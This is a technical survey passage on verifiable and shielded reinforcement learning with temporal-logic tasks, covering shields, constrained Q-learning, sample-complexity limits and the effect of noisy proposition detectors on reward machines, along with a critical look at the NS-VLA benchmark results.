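If a skill's true success probability were 0.99, it would succeed 299 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. A worse skill would be even less likely to do so. A designer who sees 299 trials without a failure can therefore claim a success probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the designer needs 473 trials in total to make the same claim.

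For a chain of five skills, all five claims have to be true. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the designer can be only 75% confident in all of them together. Being 95% confident in the whole set requires 99% confidence in each claim, which takes 459 trials without failure per skill, or 2,295 in total.

Testing the complete chain takes far fewer runs than testing each skill separately. 59 runs without failure are enough to support an overall success probability of 0.95 with 95% confidence. Separate tests are worthwhile if the designer wants to reuse the skills, because the bounds from those tests also apply to new tasks that combine the skills differently.

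The 299 trials also cover only one starting state, or one fixed distribution of starting states. Getting a bound with the same confidence for each of ten starting states would take 2,990 trials. A continuous environment has infinitely many starting states, so tests alone can't cover them all.

Neary and colleagues estimated each success rate from 300 trials with randomly chosen starting states. This measures the average over starting states, while the theorem requires the minimum, and they describe the results as rough estimates of the true bound. In the grid labyrinth, the predicted success rate for the whole task closely matched the measured one. This supports using the method to choose routes and decide which skills to train, but it doesn't prove the 0.95 success rate.

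*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the framework, in which skills observe only part of the environment's state.

### Blocking actions with a shield

Some constraints must never be violated, even though a success rate of 0.99 may be good enough for fetching a package. Alshiekh and colleagues enforce such constraints with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions both while the robot is learning and afterwards. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the shield doesn't depend on how the network works.

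The designer supplies an automaton for the safety constraint and an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified model of what may happen after each action. The abstraction doesn't need probabilities, but it must include every outcome that is possible in the real environment.

A program combines the two and treats the result as a game in which the environment chooses among the possibilities in the model and the robot chooses the actions. The program first removes all states in which a violation has occurred. It then removes every state from which the environment could force the robot into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the robot can always stay safe. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among these remaining states.

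One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 3 × 2 = 6 litres with no outflow, which would raise a tank from 93 litres to 99 but fill one that started at 94. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again. A rule that checked only the current level would act too late in both cases.

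A control barrier function also makes the controller act in advance, but it needs a prediction of the robot's exact next state, while a shield needs only the possible outcomes.

### Where the shield acts

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has finished training.

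If the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the agent learns from the result. Suppose the agent picks "into the bay", the shield changes it to "west", and the robot earns a reward. If the agent credits the reward to its original choice, it may learn that "into the bay" is a good action. A penalty for replaced actions discourages such choices but doesn't rule them out. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

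The researchers tested shields in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Building a shield took at most two seconds in the cases where they report the time. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in the grid worlds and the water tank.

In Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The rules in the mixed version of NEXUS, by contrast, permit surfacing but don't require it. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. The shield received the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, so this result assumes that the propositions are correct.

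### What the shield's guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the water tank had an unexpected second inlet, it could overflow even with the shield on. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but they argue that it's unavoidable because nobody can block unsafe actions in advance without some information about which ones are unsafe.

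A cautious model can also make the task impossible. Suppose the floor is slippery, and whatever the robot does on the corridor square next to the bay, it might slide in. Even if this happens only once in a million moves, the shield must keep the robot off that square, so the robot can't get from c to a. If the designer leaves the slide out of the model, the robot can pass, but the shield no longer guarantees that it stays out of the bay. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with probabilistic safety guarantees.

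Like a barrier function, a shield can't make the robot finish its task, because a robot that stands still in the corridor forever satisfies the shield.

### Learning to respect a constraint

Without a model of the environment, the agent can learn from experience which actions are unsafe. The Logical Options Framework penalizes unsafe actions, but the agent can accept the penalty to take a shorter route. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL) by Manganaris and colleagues instead learns safety separately from reward.

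As in the hot-dog system, the program gets the constraint for each automaton state by negating the conditions on the transitions that lead to failure. In the state "c fetched", for example, the constraint is ¬o.

A function c(s, a) gives the robustness of the current constraint, and its value is negative when the robot violates that constraint. The agent learns a safety function that predicts the lowest value c will take from now on. Suppose c is the signed distance to a forbidden region and takes the values 3, 1, −0.5 and 2 along a route. The minimum is −0.5, so the route is unsafe, even though the robot is outside the region at the other three points.

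At each step, the agent moves its estimate Q_c(s, a) towards

γ_c · min{c(s, a), Q_c(s′, a′)} + (1 − γ_c) · c(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The factor γ_c approaches 1 during training, so the second term gradually disappears. An action counts as safe if its Q_c is above zero.

The usual alternative adds up the discounted costs of future violations and requires the total to stay below a limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation a hundred steps ahead counts 0.37 times as much as one now, and the designer has to find a suitable limit. The minimum avoids this problem because a single violation makes it negative, however late it comes.

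However, the constraint applies to the expected minimum, so it does not rule out all violations. If an action leads to a minimum of +1 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth, the expected minimum is 0.8, and the action counts as safe even though it causes a violation 10% of the time. This difference matters only when outcomes depend on chance.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to an optimal policy with finitely many states and actions and suitably decreasing learning rates. The proof concerns the limit of training, so the robot may violate constraints while it learns. The proof also doesn't cover the experiments, which used neural networks in continuous environments.

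### How ACQL performed

The experiments compared ACQL with the Logical Options Framework and a reward machine on three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter, and a four-legged robot called Ant. Each policy or skill trained for five million steps. The table gives average success rates over five training runs for ACQL and the Logical Options Framework (LOF):

| Task | Point: ACQL / LOF | Quadcopter: ACQL / LOF | Ant: ACQL / LOF |
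|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 99% / 91% |
| Two goals in any order | 99% / 100% | 93% / 93% | 99% / 76% |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 100% / 0% | 95% / 15% | 85% / 9% |
| Two goals, with a region forbidden until the first | 60% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 88% / 0% |
| Two goals in a loop, avoiding a region | 63% / 0% | 83% / 0% | 78% / 0% |

The reward machine reached 61% with the point on the task of two goals in any order, and less than 4% everywhere else.

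The Logical Options Framework did about as well as ACQL without safety constraints but almost always failed with them, despite a penalty of 1,000 points for each unsafe step. The last two tasks are a poor test of the framework, because its basic version plans for tasks that end and can't express a constraint that changes during the task. The task with one goal and one forbidden region fits the framework well, so it gives the best evidence that a penalty can be less effective than a separate safety function.

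ACQL was less reliable than some of its averages suggest. On the fourth task with the point, the simplest of the three robots, the success rate over five training runs was 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. This is possible only if three of the policies always succeeded and two always failed. A designer would therefore have to test each trained policy, even for a robot this simple.

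Both main parts of the method were necessary. Replacing the minimum with the usual sum of costs reduced success on tasks with constraints from 75% to 5%. Without relabelling failed attempts with the places the robot had reached, success on all tasks except the loop fell from 92% to 13%.

The policy for the physical arm had to move it to three places in order without touching the cabinet's wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and the researchers then ran it on the real arm. They had matched the simulated cabinet exactly to the real one, so the test doesn't show how well the learned constraint holds when the two differ.

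### Why finite experience can't guarantee an LTL task

The proof for ACQL requires endless training. A guarantee for a fixed amount of training is hard to prove, and not only for ACQL. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

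Suppose the robot stands before a closed door with two switches, and its task is ◇c (eventually reach c), where c is behind the door. Each press of one switch opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other locks it forever with probability p. Otherwise, a press has no effect. The robot doesn't know which switch is which.

The best policy keeps pressing the right switch and eventually reaches c with probability 1. A policy that keeps pressing the wrong one never does. Until the robot has seen the door open or lock, it can only guess, and after N presses the probability that it has seen either is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

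N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 161 samples when p = 0.01 and at least 16,094 when p = 0.0001. Because p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every LTL formula except those that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. "The light is on now and at the next step" can be learned with a PAC guarantee, but neither ◇c nor □¬o can. In tests of existing algorithms, the number of samples needed rose sharply as p fell, as the theory predicts.

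Robots may still be able to learn such tasks despite the theorem. In a particular building, the relevant events may be common enough that a few thousand samples are plenty. But a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can't conclude from the amount of training alone that the policy is close to optimal.

The other methods in this section avoid the problem by making extra assumptions. A shield uses a model of what can happen. The skills of Neary and colleagues have time limits, so every trial ends with a clear success or failure. Without a time limit, the designer could never count a trial as failed just because the robot hadn't arrived yet.

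### Limiting the horizon or discounting

A designer can give the whole task a time limit, for example by requiring the robot to reach c within 50 steps. The theorem by Yang and colleagues then permits a PAC guarantee. But a time limit also removes some differences between tasks. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on a finite run, □◇h and ◇□h both mean only that h holds at the end. The robot could satisfy "keep returning to the charging station" by being there only at the last step.

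Alur and colleagues instead make distant events count for less. In their discounted LTL, a run gets a score between 0 and 1, with a discount factor λ below 1:

- ◇p scores λⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and 0 if it never does.
- □p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps, and 1 if it never does.

This version has a PAC learning algorithm that needs no information about the transition probabilities. If all operators use the same λ, a reward machine can represent the formula.

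But "always" now means "for as long as possible". With λ = 0.99, a robot that touches the obstacle after 500 steps scores 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993, almost as high as one that never touches it. This may be acceptable for a preference, but it's a poor substitute for a safety constraint.

Discounting also hides conflicts between rules. In ordinary LTL, □p ∧ ◇¬p is impossible to satisfy, because p can't hold forever and also fail at some point. Checking the automaton would reveal the conflict before training. In discounted LTL, if p first fails after k steps, the two parts score 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, and the formula gets the smaller score. For λ = 0.99, that score is highest at k = 69, where it is about 0.5. An agent that can control p would learn to keep it true for 69 steps and then make it false.

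### Knowing more about the environment

The designer can also keep ordinary LTL and supply some information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the recurrence time. Every run in a finite environment eventually stays within a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The recurrence time is enough steps for a run to visit every state in such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε, under any fixed policy. A run of that length therefore usually shows which states the robot will keep revisiting.

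Given this time, the algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all of LTL. It treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to success, so the agent keeps trying such actions until it has good estimates of their effects.

The difficulty is knowing the recurrence time. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit from the smallest transition probability, p_min, and the number of states, |S|:

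T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

With only twelve states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives about 89 trillion steps. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but a designer who knows only p_min can't rely on that.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know p_min by guessing it. The tasks it covers are to reach a target state, and other LTL tasks can be reduced to this kind with an automaton. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both the tolerance and the error probability to 1/2ᵏ. If the true p_min is 0.01, the assumption is correct from stage 7 on, where the guess is 1/128.

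The tolerance eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so a policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The error probabilities of all stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage on. In tests on standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly.

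This is stronger than a guarantee that the policies approach the optimum. But the stage at which it takes effect depends on p_min and on the gap between policies. The designer knows neither, so they can't calculate in advance when to stop training. This is consistent with the limit that Yang and colleagues proved.

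## What if the agent is wrong about which propositions hold?

Every guarantee about the logic layer is about sequences of labels. Model checking can prove that each successful run of the delivery task contains the label {c}, but that label shows that the robot is at package c only if the labelling function is correct.

Suppose the detector for c mistakes a shadow two squares east of the middle for package c. The label {c} moves the automaton to "c fetched", and the robot turns west. Seven moves later, the label {a} moves the automaton to "finished". The sequence {c}, {a} satisfies the formula, although package c is still at the east end. Later correct labels can't repair the mistake, because no arrow leads back from "c fetched" to "start".

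The damage depends on the proposition and on the direction of the error:

| Proposition | False alarm | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| c (at package c) | The robot leaves without c | The robot stays at c until the detector responds |
| o (touching an obstacle) | The automaton enters "violated" for no reason | A collision leaves no trace in the automaton |
| can (cancellation) | The robot leaves a behind | The robot fetches a package nobody wants |

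The other benefits of the split depend on the same detectors. A person who looks up why the robot turned west finds "c fetched", which is false. If the detector also decides which trials count as successes, a probability bound for a chain of skills applies only to the successes it registers, which may not be real. Many experiments avoid the problem. NEXUS, for example, took its objects directly from the game, but a physical robot has no such source.

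### How small errors add up

Suppose the robot is waiting for one proposition, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 2% per step, with independent errors. The probability of no false alarm in 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the automaton advances wrongly with probability 0.87. Reducing that probability to 0.05 would require a false alarm rate of at most about 1 in 2,000 steps.

A simple remedy is to advance the automaton only after two detections in a row. The probability of false alarms in two given consecutive steps is 0.02² = 0.0004, and 100 steps contain 99 such pairs, so the risk falls to about 4%. But the automaton then advances at least one step late and misses every event that lasts a single step, such as a brief cancellation signal. If the detector recognises the package in 90% of the steps the robot spends at it, a two-step visit is registered with probability 0.81, compared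 with 0.99 under the original rule.

The 4% figure also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a shadow that causes one in one frame is usually still there in the next. If half of all false alarms are immediately followed by another, and the overall rate is still 2%, the automaton advances wrongly in about 40% of 100-step runs despite the stricter rule.

### Keeping a probability for each automaton state

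The agent can keep a probability for each automaton state instead of committing to one. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that do this. These agents receive correct rewards during training, but the trained policy has to act without being told which propositions actually hold.

They prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. The hidden state is the pair (s, u) from the product process. They also prove that the choice of detector doesn't change what the best policy does, because the detector only processes observations the agent already has. A good detector makes that policy easier to learn.

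Their main example is a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite, but for each cell it has an estimate of the probability that digging there yields gold. They compare three ways of using these estimates.

The simplest method, called Naive, rounds each estimate to true or false. One pyrite cell has an estimate of 0.6 for gold, which rounds to true, so a single dig there moves the automaton to "gold obtained".

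Independent belief updating keeps the probabilities. If b(u) is the probability of automaton state u, each step computes

b_new(u) = Σ_u′ Σ_ℓ b_old(u′) · P(ℓ), over all u′ and ℓ with δ(u′, ℓ) = u

Here P(ℓ) is the detector's probability for the label ℓ. The formula multiplies the estimates from successive steps, and this goes wrong when their errors are linked. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell with an estimate of 0.3:

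1. After one dig, the probability of having gold is 0.3.
2. After two digs, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.
3. After k digs, it gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.97 for ten digs.

The correct answer is 0.3 however many times the agent digs, because the cell either yields gold or doesn't. The probability of finding none in two digs is the probability that the first fails, 0.7, times the probability that the second fails given that the first did, which is 1. The formula also uses 0.7 for the second factor. The estimate of 0.3 may be reasonable, but the method counts the same evidence again at every dig.

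The method also can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the delivery robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to having reached c, and a clear camera image then shows that it was at the wrong shelf. The probability should fall to zero. But the automaton has no arrow from "c fetched" back to "start", so no label can move any probability back to "start".

In a small grid, a designer can solve the digging problem by updating only on the first dig in each cell, but with camera images, no designer can list all the observations that share an error. The third method, temporal dependency modelling, therefore trains a network to predict the probabilities of the automaton states directly from the whole history. The training data pair each history with the true automaton state, so the network can learn that a second dig in the same place adds no information.

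### How the three methods behaved

Li and colleagues tested the methods on gold mining and three larger tasks. In the first, an agent drives along a road to collect a package and return, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. In the second, it must make sure that three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. In the third, a simulated robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. They trained the detectors for these three tasks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels.

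| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

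The driving agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light while reversing. The probability that the light is red is usually below one half, so rounding turns it into "no violation". This is dangerous because the agent learns to drive in reverse, which hides its violations from its own record.

In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent can't check this from outside the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step in the foyer as a new one-third chance that the chore is done, so after t steps it estimates the probability as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 98%, and the agent has no reason to go in. The Naive agent rounds one third down to "not done", which makes its estimate less accurate but leads it to go in, as it should. All three methods learned the colour task, probably because the car could drive closer to a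 pillar whenever its detector was unsure.

An agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as quickly as one with the true labels, and reached similar rewards, on all four tasks. An agent that had memory but didn't use the automaton made little progress. However, the network predicts the states of one particular automaton, so a new task needs new training data. Detectors for single propositions can be reused on new tasks, and this reuse is one of the main reasons for having a logic layer. The researchers also warn that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur in the data.

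A general-purpose model can detect some propositions without special training. In the traffic task, GPT-4o identified the colour of the agent's cell from rendered images, and the automaton state estimated from its answers was nearly as accurate as with a trained detector. This approach works only with the two simpler methods.

Noise also causes problems when the automaton itself is learned. ISA, for example, treats every trace as correct, so a single false label can add a wrong state to the automaton. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses both learning and using reward machines under noise.

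### Learning the labels from data

Somebody still has to build the detectors. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, learn them from recordings in which every state comes with its correct propositions. The method has two stages:

1. It trains a classifier for the propositions, such as "red", "triangle" or "circle", on the recordings.
2. For a new task, the designer writes a reward machine over these propositions. The agent practises in the environment while the classifier supplies the labels, and the machine turns those labels into rewards.

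The agent receives no true labels or rewards in the second stage. The recordings don't have to contain the task, because the machine defines how the propositions combine. A classifier that recognises colours and shapes is enough for "reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle". When rewards are rare, the agent also combines value functions learned from the recordings to estimate its progress.

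The method was tested in a grid world with image observations and on simulated robotic manipulation. Judged against the true labels, it learned a variety of tasks from limited data, including behaviours that never appeared in the recordings. It outperformed methods that learned to interpret whole tasks at once.

Training rewards the agent for producing labels, whether or not they are correct. In the delivery task, suppose that finishing earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.95. Going to the shadow and then to a takes 9 moves and earns 0.95⁹ = 0.63, while fetching the real package first takes 15 moves and earns 0.46, so a fully trained agent would choose the shadow every time. It would then keep meeting an error that a random walk would rarely meet, so the classifier's average accuracy on the recordings is weak evidence of how often the finished policy will be wrong. The agents of Li, Chen and colleagues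 have some protection against this, because their training rewards come from the true labels.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts with even less information because it treats both the reward machine and the labelling function as unknown.

### Conditions on raw measurements

A designer can also do without a separate labelling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), each arrow has a guard, a formula about the environment's state. If x is the robot's position along the corridor, the arrow from "start" to "c fetched" might have the guard x > 10.5 instead of the proposition c.

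Two guards on arrows from the same state must never hold at once, since the machine would otherwise have two possible next states. The designer therefore has to divide up the cases explicitly:

- x > 10.5 and no cancellation: go to "c fetched".
- x ≤ 10.5 and a cancellation: go to "only c needed".
- x > 10.5 and a cancellation: go to "finished".

This removes a layer of code that could contain mistakes, and it lets a reader see exactly what "at package c" means. It doesn't make the measurements more accurate, so if the position sensor is off by one square, the guard x > 10.5 still holds in the wrong place. The approach also suits positions and switch angles better than camera images, because nobody can write a short formula over pixels that picks out a package.

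### Comparing the network with the gripper

Requiring different sensors to agree avoids some of the weaknesses of repeated detections. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

A fixed grammar first splits the instruction into steps. For example, "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes "pick up the bowl," "place it in the drawer," and "close the drawer." The plan is in effect a chain-shaped automaton, with a pointer marking the current step. The network receives that step along with the full instruction.

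The network produces eight movements at a time. Before each batch, the program decides whether to move the pointer. It does so only if all of these conditions hold:

- The current step isn't the last one.
- At least two batches have passed since the last advance.
- A learned classifier, which uses the images and the robot's state, gives a probability above one half that the step is complete.
- A symbolic rule about the gripper, called the gate, is satisfied.

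For "pick", the gate requires that the last command closed the gripper and that the fingers are still apart, which means something is between them. For "place", "turn on" and "turn off", the robot must have held something during the step and then opened the gripper. For "open", "close" and "push", the gate is always satisfied, so the result depends only on the classifier.

If the classifier and the gate each had a 2% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, the probability that both would be wrong at the same moment at least once in 100 decisions would be 0.04. Requiring two detections in a row gives the same probability, but the agent has to wait for the second detection. The errors of the classifier and the gate are also more likely to be independent than those of two consecutive detections, since a shadow on the camera doesn't change the distance between the fingers.

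Zhu and colleagues prove a result they call certified execution. Whatever the classifier has learned, the pointer goes through the steps in order without skipping or repeating any, stays on each completed step for at least two decisions, and leaves it only when the gate is satisfied. The proof is short because the program multiplies four conditions, each 0 or 1, and a single 0 keeps the pointer where it is.

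The result assumes that the grammar produced the right plan and that the gripper readings are correct. It doesn't guarantee anything about opening, closing or pushing, and it doesn't prove that the robot completes the task. The pointer also can't go back, so the robot never returns to a step it left too early.

A test of the gate compared the pointer with the simulator's record of progress. An advance counted as correct if the robot completed the step no more than three batches later. With the gate, 68.2% of 940 advances were correct, compared with 23.2% of 1,220 without it. Almost a third of the advances certified by the gate still didn't match real progress.

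The gate had much less effect on success. In 500 test episodes of long tasks, the robot succeeded 40.6% of the time with the gate and 39.0% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero. The network always receives the full instruction and the current images, which may let it act correctly even when the pointer is wrong. The gate therefore mainly improves the record that a person would read.

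### The benchmark results

The table compares NS-VLA with VLA-Adapter, the model it builds on. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups, including LIBERO-Long, which contains the long tasks. LIBERO-Plus varies the camera, lighting, wording and other conditions. Both models trained on five demonstrations per task, and NS-VLA also practised in simulation.

| Test | NS-VLA | VLA-Adapter |
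|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 42.0% | 29.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 51.8% | 45.4% |
| Physical arm, 100 trials each | 60% | 40% |

These figures exaggerate the symbolic part's contribution. On three of the four LIBERO groups, NS-VLA doesn't split the instruction at all, so the pointer plays no role. VLA-Adapter's 29.3% on the long tasks is the average of three training runs that scored 0%, 42.5% and 45.5%. The two successful runs both did slightly better than the NS-VLA run in the table. Across three training runs and more test episodes, NS-VLA averaged 45.3% and VLA-Adapter 29.5%, so NS-VLA's clearest advantage is that none of its runs failed completely.

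The LIBERO-Plus comparison uses the failed VLA-Adapter run, which solved none of the 300 long variants. On the other 900 variants, VLA-Adapter solved 545 and NS-VLA solved 542. In a separate test with one of the working runs, NS-VLA solved 47.1% of all the long variants and VLA-Adapter solved 31.2%.

The lead of 20 successes in 100 trials on the physical arm is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was just as large on the tasks that only required picking something up, which have no sequence of steps to track.

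### When the label is correct but means the wrong thing

The remedies catch different errors:

| Remedy | One-off false alarm | Repeated error with one cause | Correct label with the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detections in a row | Usually | No | No |
| Independent belief updating | Keeps it as a doubt | No, it becomes more certain | No |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Usually | Yes, if the training data cover it | No |
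| Labels learned from data | Only if the classifier is accurate | No, and training can exploit it | Only if people labelled what they meant |
| Guards on raw measurements | No | No | No, but a reader can inspect the condition |
| Gripper gate | For grasping and releasing | Yes, if the gripper readings are unaffected | No |

The gate in NS-VLA illustrates the last column. Its rule for "pick" tests whether the robot is holding something, but not what it is holding. If the arm picks up a mug instead of the bowl, the fingers are apart, the reading is correct, and the gate's condition is met. Only the classifier could then stop the pointer from advancing.

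The delivery task has had the same flaw from the start. The proposition c means that the robot is at package c, but the customer wants the robot to bring the package. Even with perfect detectors, a robot that drives to both ends of the corridor and picks up nothing satisfies the formula. A better sensor would only detect more reliably that the robot was there, and a network trained on these labels would learn the same definition.

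Finding such an error requires comparing the labels with a measure of success that doesn't depend on them. Zhu and colleagues could use the simulator's record. For a delivery robot, the measure could be as simple as asking the customer whether the packages arrived.
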